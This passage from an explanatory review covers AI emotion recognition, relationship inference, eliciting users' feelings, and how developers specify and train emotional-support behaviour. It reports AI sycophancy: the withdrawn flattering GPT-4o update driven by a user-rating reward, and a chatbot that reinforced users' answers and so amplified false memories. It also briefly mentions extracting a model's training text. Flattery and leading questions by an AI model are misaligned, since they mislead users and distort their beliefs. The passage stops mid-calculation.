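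AttuneBench measured this second ability separately. After each turn, the participant compared three replies: the original, a new one that the same model wrote after learning the participant's preferences, and one that the participant wrote. The evaluated models had to predict which reply the participant preferred in each pair. Opus 4.7 did best, with 64.6% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of this success might come from recognising which reply a human wrote, since people may prefer their own.

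Lubrano and colleagues also compared each model's full ranking of the replies with the participant's, using Kendall's τ. This is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Three replies make three pairs, so getting two right and one wrong gives (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Opus 4.7 averaged 0.34. Five models had negative averages. GPT-5.4, Qwen 2.5 72B and xAI's Grok 4 were between −0.125 and −0.135, so they tended to rank the replies against the participants' preferences. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were so close to zero that their rankings had almost no relation to the participants'.

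In the human pilot, the three readers predicted between 50% and 72.2% of the preferences correctly. The best reader beat every model's average, and the worst did no better than chance. One reader had been the participant in one of the seven conversations, but weeks later correctly predicted only 60% of their own preferences from it. What someone wants from a reply may therefore depend partly on when they are asked, which would limit how well any model could score.

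Participants also answered separate questions about what a reply did and what they wanted it to do. For example, they said whether a reply had given advice before asking any clarifying questions, and whether they would have wanted it to. The models correctly predicted 83% to 86% of the answers about what the reply did, and 77% to 83% of those about what the participant wanted. Every model did worse on the second kind of question, by 3.0 to 7.6 percentage points. What a reply did is usually visible in the text, but the participant may never have expressed what they wanted. AttuneBench's *Leaderboard* puts chance at about 50% for both kinds, although a model that always gave the more common answer to each question would probably do better than that.

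The results support treating emotion recognition and preference prediction as separate abilities. Across the 2,200 combinations of model and conversation, partial-credit emotion scores had almost no correlation with success at predicting preferences (−0.04). Scores from such short conversations are noisy, which can hide a real relationship, but individual models show the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest emotion score but predicted preferences at chance level (0.503), while Opus 4.7 was best at predicting preferences but only average at recognising emotion. Emotions were hardest to recognise, and preferences easiest to predict, in conversations where the participant's mood got worse. Lubrano and colleagues suggest that people who are feeling worse may have stronger preferences about replies.

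Knowing what people want may itself involve more than one ability. After each conversation, participants chose up to two things they had mainly wanted, such as being listened to or getting help with a decision. GPT-5.4 was the best model at identifying these goals but the worst at ranking the replies. Opus 4.7 was the best at choosing between replies but the worst at predicting whether the participant wanted particular features in them. Picking the better of two finished replies means weighing everything about them at once, including tone and length, which a list of features might not capture.

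An assistant can sometimes respond well without recognising the user's emotion. One participant quoted on the results site asked to discuss the matter from a psychological angle and complained of poor guidance so far. A model could act on that request without knowing whether the participant was upset, irritable or merely interested. Similarly, if Dana says she just wants to vent, the assistant can listen without deciding whether she is hurt or angry.

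## Can a model infer how two people treat each other?

If Dana asks what is going on between her and Sam, the assistant has to make inferences about both of them, even though Sam is not in the conversation. Researchers have tested models on three tasks of this kind: naming a relationship (siblings, colleagues), describing its dynamics (such as power, closeness, or a cycle of attack or withdrawal), and predicting its future. Dana has already said that Sam is her partner, so her question is about the relationship's dynamics and perhaps its future.

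Knowing what relationship two people have is not enough to tell how they behave toward each other. *PIVOTS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two parent-child scenes, one warm and cooperative, the other tense and adversarial.

### Naming the relationship

Much of the recent work on naming relationships uses Seamless Interaction, which contains more than 4,000 hours of recorded conversations between two people. For many of the pairs, it also records their relationship, such as friends, siblings or coworkers. In *Who Are They to Each Other?*, Guan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 607 of these conversations and asked whether the speakers already knew each other and, if so, how. From transcripts alone, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered the first question correctly 67.7% of the time and the second 42.6% of the time. Their best method for transcripts raised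 these figures to 71.2% and 46.0%. Three copies of the model propose answers, a judge compares the answers in pairs and eliminates one, and the remaining two copies revise theirs before a final comparison.

Always guessing the most common answer would have scored higher. The speakers knew each other in 441 of the 607 conversations, so always answering "familiar" would have been right 72.7% of the time. Of those 441 conversations, 273 were between friends, so always answering "friends" would have been right for 61.9% of them.

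Accuracy can penalise a model for trying to find the rarer cases, so Guan and colleagues put more weight on macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each answer and so counts strangers as much as familiar pairs. On the first question, the best transcript method had a macro F1 of 62.5%, while always answering "familiar" would give about 42%. The transcripts therefore contained some evidence of whether two people knew each other. The models found much less evidence of how they knew each other, and the same method recognised only 3 of the 102 family conversations and 11 of the 51 between romantic partners.

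More reasoning did not help GPT-5.4, which named the kind of relationship correctly 41.4% of the time in its ordinary setting but only 25.5% at its highest reasoning setting. People also found the task hard. On a sample of 50 conversations, individual readers of the transcripts were right 70.6% of the time about familiarity and 29.6% about the kind of relationship, and they agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance.

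In *FriendBench*, Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which neither the most common answer nor the topic could reveal the correct answer. They chose 96 pairs from the same collection, half of them strangers, and took a 20-second clip from each. Every pair was discussing the same type of question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. They tested 26 models, along with about 90 people for each format.

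| Format | Best model | Average person | Majority vote of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 56.2% | 49.9% | 51.0% |
| Sound | 66.7% | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| Video with sound | 66.7% | 60.9% | 71.9% |

With only a transcript, no model was reliably better than chance at telling strangers from familiar pairs. The best one mostly answered "stranger", so it recognised 91.7% of the strangers but only 20.8% of the familiar pairs. Hearing the pair helped both models and people, but only people gained reliably from seeing them as well.

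Sturges, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *DyShip*, trained small classifiers on sound features, without a transcript. One of them used spectrograms, which show how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies over time. It told familiar pairs from strangers 87.8% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the best language-model result from Guan and colleagues. The comparison favours the classifier, which had trained on about 580 hours of the same collection, and the test conversations came from only 55 pairs. The best classifier using a single kind of feature scored 85.2% on whether the speakers were family. If the test set has the same proportion of family pairs as Guan and colleagues', always answering "not family" would score about 83%, so 85.2% is barely an improvement.

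Whether two people have met before is a fact, so labeling it requires no interpretation. A label such as "friends" is more open to disagreement, and Guan and colleagues do not report whether both people in each pair confirmed it. The larger problem for an assistant that reads typed messages is that much of the useful evidence is in the sound of the conversation.

### Describing the dynamics

Couples therapy is closer to Dana's question, because both partners are present and talking about the relationship. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE-BENCH*, tested ten models on 191 clips from filmed couple and family sessions. At a given moment in a couple's session, the model had to choose one of six patterns:

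- one partner pursues and the other withdraws (another name for demand/withdraw)
- both attack
- both withdraw
- the conflict starts to soften
- the partners cooperate
- the signals are mixed or the pattern is changing

Family sessions had eight patterns, including a parent and child siding against another member. Across both kinds of session, the models matched the label 40.5% of the time on average, and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, matched it 45.6% of the time. Guessing at random among six patterns would be right 17% of the time, but always choosing the most common pattern would do better, because some patterns are much more common than others.

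The same models were better at recognising what a speaker felt than what the speaker thought of someone else in the room. Hu and colleagues used an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's responses), which gave average scores of 4.05 out of 5 for emotions and 3.58 for views of another person. One reason they give for the gap is that partners often express these views indirectly, by talking to the therapist, and that hurt can come out as anger.

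Accuracy rose and fell during the sessions rather than declining steadily, which suggests that changes in how a couple interacted caused more errors than the length of the conversation. Couples who were attacking each other, for example, usually softened before they cooperated. An accurate description of how two people treat each other may therefore be wrong a day later.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the labels from the videos and subtitles, and three PhD-level annotators corrected them. A score of 45.6% therefore measures agreement with outside observers, but the partners might see their own behavior differently. Someone the annotators recorded as withdrawing might say they were trying not to make things worse.

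Zhang and colleagues used scales instead of patterns. Models rate each relationship in videos of two or more people interacting, once from each person's point of view. The ratings run from −2 to +2 on six scales: how equal the power is, how deeply the people are involved, how pleasant or hostile the relationship is, how personal or task-focused it is, how lasting it is, and how cooperative or competitive it is.

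The researchers used two sets of videos, and guessing would score 20% on either. GPT-5 matched the labels 56.9% of the time on one set and 58.9% on the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.7% and 54.7%, and Qwen3-32B-VL, the best of the open models, scored 34.5% and 40.8%. When the researchers gave Qwen only the dialogue and replaced words such as "father" and "boss" with neutral placeholders, its accuracy fell by 2.5 points on one set and 4.2 on the other. These words helped Qwen, but it did not rely on them alone.

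GPT-5 had an advantage because it also drafted the labels. The researchers revised 25.3% of its scores and warn that the rest may have anchored their judgment and inflated GPT-5's result. Labels that describe a person's point of view have a further weakness, because the researchers estimated them without a report from that person. If a video shows a daughter arguing with her father, for example, the label for how she sees him is the researchers' estimate.

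### Predicting the future

Researchers can check a prediction about a couple against what later happens. *RELATE-Sim* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used surveys of real couples and a follow-up two years later. A language model turned the initial questionnaires into a short profile of each partner, with a few rules for what that person tends to do in particular situations. Two language-model agents then played the partners in invented scenes at turning points, such as a talk about exclusivity, a fight or a move to another city. A separate program, the Scene Master, set up each scene, offered three or four possible actions to whichever partner had to act, and estimated the couple's commitment afterwards.

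The researchers ran five simulations for each of 101 couples. After each simulation, a model predicted the couple's status from the scenes and the commitment estimates, and the researchers took the most common of the five predictions as final. These final predictions were right about whether the couple would still be together in 65 cases (64.4%). Predictions from the profiles alone were right in 49 cases (48.5%), no better than a coin toss.

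The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 29 percentage points. The simulation was not compared with predicting that every couple would stay together. If, hypothetically, 70 of the 101 couples did, that prediction would be right 69% of the time, more often than the simulation.

A second analysis, of 71 couples, compared those whose relationship status had risen with those whose status had fallen. On a five-point scale, the gap between the two groups' average commitment scores was 0.06 with profiles alone and 0.17 with simulation. The gap was still small with simulation, though Yue and colleagues emphasise that it tripled. The simulation also lowered both groups' scores.

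The outcome labels are better grounded than the dynamics labels because they come from the follow-up survey of the couples' relationship status. But relationship status is a narrow outcome, since two people can stay together for two years and treat each other badly. The simulated fights also never took place, so a correct prediction does not confirm the simulation's explanation of why a couple broke up. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaires came from a study of substance use and that the simulation leaves out the timing and severity of events such as illness and financial trouble. Even so, the simulation had information about both partners, which Dana's assistant lacks.

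### Working backwards from a choice

Unlike these benchmarks, inverse planning specifies how an observer should infer people's relationship from their behaviour. The observer assumes that people tend to choose sensibly from the options available to them, then looks for circumstances that would make the observed choice sensible.

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to how formal or intimate a relationship is. In one example, Alice and Bob take bites from the same burrito at a food truck. An onlooker would probably infer that they are close friends or a couple, since colleagues would find this uncomfortable. The inference is weaker if they are very hungry and there is no knife nearby, because even colleagues might then share.

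The model gives each possible action *a* a utility, which is its benefit minus its costs:

*U*(*a*) = *w*₁ · *d* · *g*(*a*) − *w*₂ · effort(*a*) − *w*₃ · risk(*a*) · (1 − *I*)^*γ*

*d* is how much the pair want the outcome, and *g*(*a*) is how fully the action achieves it. Effort is how physically demanding the action is, and risk is how far it exposes the two people to each other, for example by sharing saliva. *I* is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 (formal) to 1 (intimate). The last term is the discomfort of the action, which is zero when *I* is 1. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ set the importance of each term, and *γ* controls how quickly intimacy reduces discomfort.

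Actions with higher utility are more likely. To get the probability of one action, the model compares it with every available action *b*:

*P*(*a* | *I*) = exp *U*(*a*) / Σ exp *U*(*b*)

The observer then works backwards:

*P*(*I* | *a*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *I*)^*α* · *P*(*I*)

*P*(*I*) is how likely each level of intimacy seemed before the action, and *α* controls how strongly the observer responds to the action. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". When *α* is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence.

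Suppose (the numbers are invented) that eating the burrito has a utility of 2 for the pair and walking away has a utility of 0. Sharing bites takes no effort, but discomfort lowers its utility by 3 for colleagues and by nothing for a couple. The effort of fetching a knife lowers utility by 0.5. Sharing bites then has a utility of −1 for colleagues and 2 for a couple, while using the knife has a utility of 1.5 for both. The formula gives colleagues a 6% chance of sharing bites and a couple a 57% chance. An observer who thought the pair equally likely to be colleagues or a couple would be 90% sure they are a couple after seeing them share bites. If the nearest knife is so far away that fetching it lowers utility by 3, the chances become 21% and 84%, and the observer should be only 80% sure.

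Chen and colleagues tested the model in six experiments with 1,554 people in the United States. In the two experiments on inferring a relationship from food sharing, 359 people rated how formal or intimate each relationship was, before and after learning what the pair did. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, listed the alternative actions and rated their features. The formulas in Chen and colleagues' model then used those ratings to calculate predictions. The researchers fitted the model to 15 scenarios at a time and predicted the remaining one. The predictions correlated at 0.987 with the average changes in people's ratings, close to the maximum of 0.997 that the consistency of the ratings allowed.

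People also inferred less intimacy from shared bites when the pair badly wanted the food or could not easily get a knife, as the burrito example suggests they should. A simpler model that treated risky contact as a direct sign of intimacy did not capture this. The full model did about as well on scenarios without food, such as letting someone use an unlocked phone or confiding the details of a breakup.

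These correlations are very high partly because they compare averages, which hide disagreements between individuals. The researchers also adjusted how the model weights alternatives after seeing where its predictions were off. More importantly, the pairs were fictional, so the experiments cannot show how often people's inferences about relationships are correct, though they are good evidence about how people make them.

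The model also treats the pair as a single decision-maker with a shared understanding of the relationship. Chen and colleagues note that this leaves out cases where the two people have different expectations, such as when one goes along reluctantly. Dana and Sam may well be such a case, since Sam alone chose not to answer, if it was a choice.

### Two explanations for Sam's silence

The logic still applies to one person's choice. Suppose that Sam is either punishing Dana or overwhelmed and unable to face a conversation, and that these are the only two possibilities. Each has a starting probability of 0.5, and under each there is a 0.7 chance that Sam would stay silent. Bayes' rule then gives

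*P*(punishing | silence) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5

Sam's silence doesn't favor either explanation, because both predict it equally well. An assistant could write equally persuasive paragraphs about silence as a way of controlling a partner and about people who shut down under stress. Neither paragraph would contain a new fact about Sam, so they shouldn't change how likely each explanation seems. If the assistant endorses one explanation anyway, Dana may become more certain without having learned anything about Sam.

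Dana has also mentioned that Sam went silent after their last argument. If each silence has a 0.7 chance under either explanation, two silences have a 0.49 chance under each, so the probability of punishment is still 0.5. The silences don't correct a bad starting estimate either. If a model's training text has led it to start at 0.8 for punishment, it stays at 0.8 after taking them into account.

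To tell whether Sam's silence was punishment or a sign of being overwhelmed, the assistant needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. If Sam was chatting happily with friends that evening, for example, that fits punishment better. What else Sam could have done also matters, as it did with the burrito. The silence needs more explaining if Sam was holding the phone and could easily have typed "let's talk tomorrow" than if Sam was at work with the phone in a locker. The assistant could ask Dana about such things, as long as the answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

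Suppose that after an argument, Sam is equally likely to be punishing Dana or to be overwhelmed. The next morning, Sam is cold with probability 0.6 if he is punishing her and 0.2 if he is overwhelmed. Observing that Sam is cold on one such morning, chosen at random, would raise the probability of punishment from 0.5 to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

But Dana chooses which mornings to mention. Suppose there have been five arguments, the same explanation applies to all of them, and she will describe a cold morning if there was at least one. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99 if Sam is punishing her and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67 if Sam is overwhelmed. Hearing about a cold morning should then raise the probability of punishment only to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.67), or about 0.60. An assistant that treated her example as a typical morning would estimate 0.75, which is too high.

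If Dana described all five mornings and Sam had been cold on only one, the probability of punishment would fall to 0.16. The same true statement, that Sam was cold after an argument, can therefore lead to opposite conclusions depending on what she leaves out. She may leave out the ordinary mornings unintentionally, because a cold one is easier to remember. She might also not think to mention that her message at nine was an insult, which would suggest a third explanation, that Sam was hurt.

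A selective account can also make a partner look better. Someone who is ashamed or afraid may leave out the worst evenings, and an assistant that took the rest as typical would conclude too quickly that the partner was overwhelmed. If the assistant doesn't know whether Dana's account makes Sam look better or worse, it can't correct for this just by taking Sam's side a little more. Sam's account would be selective too, but probably about different things, so the facts both accounts agreed on would be a better basis for judging the relationship.

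## How can a system ask people about their feelings and relationships?

When an assistant doesn't know what Dana has left out, it can ask her. Researchers call this elicitation, and there is evidence that it works better than guessing. *ASIDE* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites 25 experiments on how accurately people judge each other. Telling people to imagine someone else's perspective did not make them more accurate, but getting it directly from that person did. The experiments tested people rather than language models, though a model has no better access to Dana's mind than a friend has.

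Dana can report what she felt and what Sam did. On what Sam felt, she can only offer a guess of her own.

### Four ways of asking

| Method | What an assistant might write to Dana | What it is best for |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What was going through your mind at midnight?" | Things the assistant had not thought of |
| Reflecting back | "It sounds as if the silence bothered you more than the argument did. Is that right?" | Checking an interpretation |
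| Repeated brief reports | "How did this morning go, from 1 to 7?" (every day for two weeks) | Patterns, including ordinary days |
| Structured interview | "When you decide how to answer Sam, what do you pay attention to?" | What matters to her |

*EmoHarbor* (2026), a test of emotional support by language models, includes guidelines that recommend open questions about a person's background, emotions, experiences and needs. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) gives a narrower instruction to ask one brief question that resolves an ambiguity and avoid combining several. An open question lets Dana raise something unexpected, but it also lets her choose which mornings to describe. A narrower question can then cover the mornings she left out.

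When a system restates what a person said, the person can correct it. In *PAIR* (2026), a study of a conversational agent, fourteen participants valued the agent's clarifying and follow-up questions. One thought it had a good grasp of the situation after three or four exchanges, while another found its questions off track. Participants corrected the agent's emotion labels and its understanding of the context and the support they wanted. Valence fell by 0.273 on average in the sessions with corrections and rose by 0.559 in the others. The agent had presumably misunderstood people in the sessions with corrections, so the drop doesn't show that correcting an agent is bad for them.

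On average, participants in *PAIR* rated how well the agent understood them at 5.45 out of 7. They never saw the agent's numerical estimates of their emotions, and their ratings had little to do with how accurate those estimates were. So Dana may say she feels understood even when the assistant has misread her.

Psychologists call the third method experience sampling. A person answers the same one or two questions many times, often when a phone prompts them, so each answer depends less on memory. This method would also have helped with Dana's five mornings by covering the ordinary ones as well as the cold ones. Its weakness is that reports can be missing. If Dana is too upset to answer on the worst mornings, the record will make her life look better than it is.

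*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) used a month of ordinary chat instead of brief reports. Twenty people texted a chatbot, averaging 159 exchanges each, and a model then predicted their answers to a 57-item questionnaire about values. The predictions agreed moderately with their own answers, but the model overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Participants objected when it made too much of things they had happened to mention. Even so, 13 of the 20 finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Long contact gives a model more material, but people still need a chance to say which parts of it matter.

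### Interviews about what matters

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed a structured interview to find out what people value. They wanted to use it to decide how a model should answer everyone, but a system could also ask one person the same questions. They define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". For someone choosing a restaurant where they can reconnect with an old friend, "open tonight" is instrumental, while "quiet enough for a close conversation" reflects something the person cares about.

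GPT-4 interviewed 500 people, a representative sample of Americans, in five steps:

1. The participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT and said what it should consider in its answer. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from the parent of a ten-year-old who refused to do homework, and the last was about the weapons of the January 6 rioters.
2. GPT-4 asked what the participant paid attention to when making such a choice. If the reply was a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good the rule was meant to protect. If the participant was stuck, it could ask for a story from their own life, or about someone they admired.
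3. GPT-4 checked that the items on the resulting list mattered in themselves.
4. It wrote them up as a "values card" with a title and a short summary, which the participant could edit until satisfied.
5. The participant read three stories by GPT-4, each about someone who moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser.

The researchers linked two values when most participants agreed that one was wiser than the other in a particular context. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 links.

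In the interview, 97% of participants reached a values card, including people who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". The whole process took a median of 15 minutes, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. These figures show that people recognised themselves in the cards and accepted the procedure, but they are weaker evidence that the cards describe how people actually choose. Dana's card might list "chances for both of us to calm down" and "whether I am saying what I mean", which would help an assistant draft a message to Sam but would not explain Sam's silence.

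At the time, Klingefjord and colleagues were training a model on a larger moral graph and did not yet know whether people would prefer it. Later in 2024 the same institute, the Meaning Alignment Institute, released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small model that marks which parts of its replies draw on which values. Its training conversations were synthetic, so it does not show whether interviews make a better model. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to markets and democratic institutions, and described such structured models of value as "still mostly theoretical".

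AI interviews have meanwhile reached many more people. Anthropic tested an interviewer built on Claude with 1,250 professionals, then used it for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which drew on interviews with people in 159 countries and 70 languages. The interviews covered how people use AI and what they hope and fear from it. Anthropic says the findings help shape how it builds Claude. The interviews show that a model can ask a great many people open questions, but their findings are little help in working out what Dana wants tonight.

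### What one answer is worth

A system can calculate how much more useful one question is than another. The assistant could not tell from Sam's silence alone whether he was overwhelmed or punishing Dana, so it could ask whether he returned to the subject the day after the previous argument.

Suppose that the same explanation applies to both silences and that the odds are even. Suppose also that the answer is yes with probability 0.8 if Sam was overwhelmed and 0.2 if he was punishing her. Each answer multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two explanations:

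- A yes multiplies the odds of "overwhelmed" by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. They go from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.8.
- A no multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4. They go from 1:1 to 1:4, a probability of 0.2.

The value of the question is the amount of uncertainty it removes on average. For two explanations with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the uncertainty in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

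This is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when one explanation is certain. After either answer, the more likely explanation has a probability of 0.8, and *H*(0.8) = 0.72. The two answers are equally likely beforehand, so the expected gain is

1 − (0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.72) = 0.28 bits

One good question therefore removes a little over a quarter of the uncertainty. The starting point still matters, because if the assistant had started with a probability of 0.8 for punishment, a yes would only bring it to even odds.

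The calculation also helps with an objection from Edelman and colleagues. They argue that follow-up questions only postpone the problem if a system has no criteria for an adequate answer. They are writing about values, but the objection also applies to feelings and relationships. An assistant that has not worked out which answers would fit which explanation can ask Dana ten questions and be no better informed.

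### Asking both partners

Dana's answers still give only one side of the relationship. In interviews that Zhang and colleagues held before building ASIDE, one woman said that her partner's AI "kept exaggerating and deepening the conflict" after he gave it only his side. ASIDE instead has both partners revisit an old text argument, which it replays as a scene with two small pixel-art figures.

The couple supply the chat log, and each privately describes their main concern, their dominant emotion and the circumstances. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then selects between 5 and 12 moments, such as escalations, misunderstandings and gaps in communication. It encodes them in a format called Relationship Scripting Language, which separates what people said from what they may have been thinking. If Dana and Sam used it, the moment around her message at nine might look like this:

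| Layer | Contents | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Dana's message, word for word, and a narrator's line such as "Three hours pass" | Nobody |
| Interpretation | A guess at each person's thoughts, in the first person, with an emotion label | Both partners |
| Staging | Where the figures stand, which way they face and how close they are | The model sets it |

Because the dialogue is locked, Dana cannot change an insult she sent into a harmless question. The narrator's line can mention timing or visible actions but must not attribute a motive. These rules separate events from interpretation only imperfectly, since choosing a dozen moments from a long argument and moving the figures apart both involve interpretation.

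The partners then go through three phases:

1. Each corrects the guesses about their own thoughts.
2. Each separately corrects the guesses about the other's thoughts, without seeing the other's edits.
3. Once both have finished, they watch the scene together. Each figure's thought bubble now shows what the partner believed that person was thinking, with the model's original guess struck through if the partner changed it. Afterwards, "divergence cards" set each person's own account beside the partner's version.

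This order came from a pilot study. When people began with their partner's thoughts, some projected their own feelings onto the partner. Others softened toward their partner and then described less accurately how they had felt during the argument.

Of the ten couples in the study, eight were mixed-sex, one was two men and one was two women. Participants were 18 to 36 years old, with an average age of 22.9. The argument had to be more than a week old. The researchers excluded couples with partner violence or severe distress because revealing private thoughts could be dangerous for them. Sessions took place in Chinese by video call and lasted about an hour. Each person reread the chat log, filled in a questionnaire, went through the three phases, filled in the questionnaire again and gave an interview.

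Participants accepted 64.8% of the model's guesses about themselves, modified 29.6% and rejected 5.6%. For guesses about their partner, they accepted 69.2%, modified 23.3% and rejected 7.5%. Wrong guesses were sometimes useful because they prompted people to say what was right. One woman revised nine of the guesses about herself, in one case replacing a grievance with "Hurry up and say you care about me". She also needed her partner's own account to learn that he had meant a short pause when he wrote "let's cool down for a bit". She had expected a long silence, a misunderstanding similar to Dana's.

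On seven-point scales, median confidence in understanding the partner rose from 4.17 to 5.33, and median empathic concern rose from 5.83 to 6.33. Willingness to consider the partner's perspective and to engage with the conflict also rose, but those changes were not statistically significant. There was no comparison group, so an hour of structured reflection without ASIDE might have produced similar gains. The study also measured confidence rather than accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues cite research in which trying to take someone's perspective made people more confident without making them more accurate.

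The method requires both people to take part willingly. Dana could not use it at midnight, and if Sam declined, she would have only a guess about his thoughts, without his corrections.

### Misreports, fatigue and leading questions

People sometimes report their feelings inaccurately because they are embarrassed or have not worked them out. The woman who revised nine guesses explained that during the argument she had been saying the opposite of what she meant. Unreliable answers still provide some information. If Dana has a one in ten chance of misremembering whether Sam returned to the subject, whichever explanation is true, the probabilities of a yes under the two explanations become 0.74 and 0.26, and the question yields 0.17 bits instead of 0.28. It also helps to ask Dana what Sam did rather than why he did it, because she could have seen what he did.

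A system can also rely less on what people can say about themselves. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), participants play role-playing games in which their actions show their values. A language model acting as an anthropologist then builds a moral profile from the game, the participants' own notes, the researchers' notes and a follow-up session. This method does not depend on self-awareness alone, but it gives the model more to interpret.

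Questions also tire people. One ASIDE participant found the sentence-by-sentence editing tedious, and another said the matter didn't deserve so much time. Later questions also yield less information. After a yes to the first, a second, independent question of the same quality would yield only 0.18 bits. An assistant can reasonably stop asking when no likely answer would change its reply.

Leading questions are a more serious problem because they can change the answer. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) tested this with a video of a robbery. A chatbot playing a police interviewer asked whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The researchers had instructed it to agree with participants' answers and reinforce them. It led to more false memories than a questionnaire or a scripted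 chatbot did. The instruction to agree makes this a harsh test, but a sycophantic assistant may do much the same without being told to.

Dana's assistant could make a similar mistake by asking, "He just ignored it the next day too, didn't he?" Suppose that in half of the cases where Sam had returned to the subject, this question leads her to say that he ignored it. The chance of hearing that he returned falls to 0.4 if he was overwhelmed and 0.1 if he was punishing her, and the question now provides only 0.09 bits of information. Worse, after hearing that he ignored it, the assistant should put the probability that he was overwhelmed at 0.4, but it would put it at 0.2 if it took her answer at face value.

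Suggestions can lead people in the same way. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long dialogue it becomes hard to tell what users would have said themselves from what they accepted because a model proposed it. Participants may have accepted ASIDE's guesses at high rates because the guesses were good, or they may have settled for them, which is easier to do with guesses about a partner's thoughts than about one's own. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk with their stories, which GPT-4 wrote to make the change of values seem like a gain in wisdom.

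An assistant can avoid much of the problem by asking an open question before it offers any interpretation, and by not praising one answer over another. For example, it could ask Dana, "What happened the next day?" Dana could answer that Sam apologised, sulked or went to work early, and the question doesn't hint at which answer the assistant expects.

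## How do developers specify and train responses to a user's feelings?

An assistant can ask Dana good questions and still respond badly to her answers. Its response depends largely on what its developers want it to do and which replies they reward in training. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document describing the behaviour they want, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec.

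### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* discusses emotional support as part of a wider concern for users' wellbeing. Anthropic wants Claude to consider a person's long-term flourishing as well as what they want right now. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Dana might endorse relying on Claude to word a message to Sam, but not to tell her every week whether Sam loves her.

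Anthropic regards flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, and it considers moralising disrespectful. It also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. So Claude could tell Dana that it doubts an ultimatum will work, then help her write one anyway.

Anthropic's constitution mostly gives reasons instead of fixed rules. Its example of a bad rule is "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". Training a model to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person might teach it to put protecting itself from blame ahead of meeting their needs.

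OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. In the early-2025 edition, OpenAI made the default style warm and empathetic, and explained how to balance users' autonomy against precautions to avoid harm. It also asked for the same factual answer however a question is phrased, and for honest feedback instead of empty praise, warning against acting like "a sponge that doles out praise" (quoted in The Decoder). OpenAI has since added guidance on teenagers, which includes encouraging offline relationships, according to *OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens*.

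On these points, the two companies want similar replies to Dana that are warm without flattering her and leave the decisions to her. Both let businesses that build on their models narrow what the assistant will discuss. Anthropic gives "don't discuss emotionally difficult topics" as an example of an instruction Claude should generally follow, though Claude should still tell Dana that it can't help so that she can look elsewhere.

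These principles are hard to apply. "That sounds hurtful" could be empathy or flattery, depending on what Sam did and how Dana feels about it, and neither document can include those facts.

### From a document to training

One way developers can use such a document in training is to train the model on the text itself. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its instructions. Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, confirmed that Anthropic had used the description in training.

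Developers can also turn the document into example replies. A person or a model reads it, writes a suitable answer to a message like Dana's, and the developers fine-tune the assistant on the result, which means training it further to produce such answers. (Anthropic has trained Claude on relationship guidance in particular.)

Developers can also use the constitution as a standard for comparing replies, then train a preference model on those comparisons. A grader applying it should prefer a reply that asks Dana what usually happens after an argument to one that tells her Sam is punishing her, because no one in the conversation knows whether that is true.

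This works only if graders notice the unsupported claim, but an LLM judge reads the same one-sided account as the assistant. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution.

### Ratings from users

Users' own ratings are cheaper to collect than careful grading, and they come from the person whose feelings the reply addresses. But a user can give a thumbs-up to a reply that is wrong about someone else.

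In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. Peters, in *OpenAI says its GPT-4o update could be ‘uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress’*, quotes the company's admission that the update had made ChatGPT's default personality "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

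A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the total reward is

*R* = *m* + *w* · *a*

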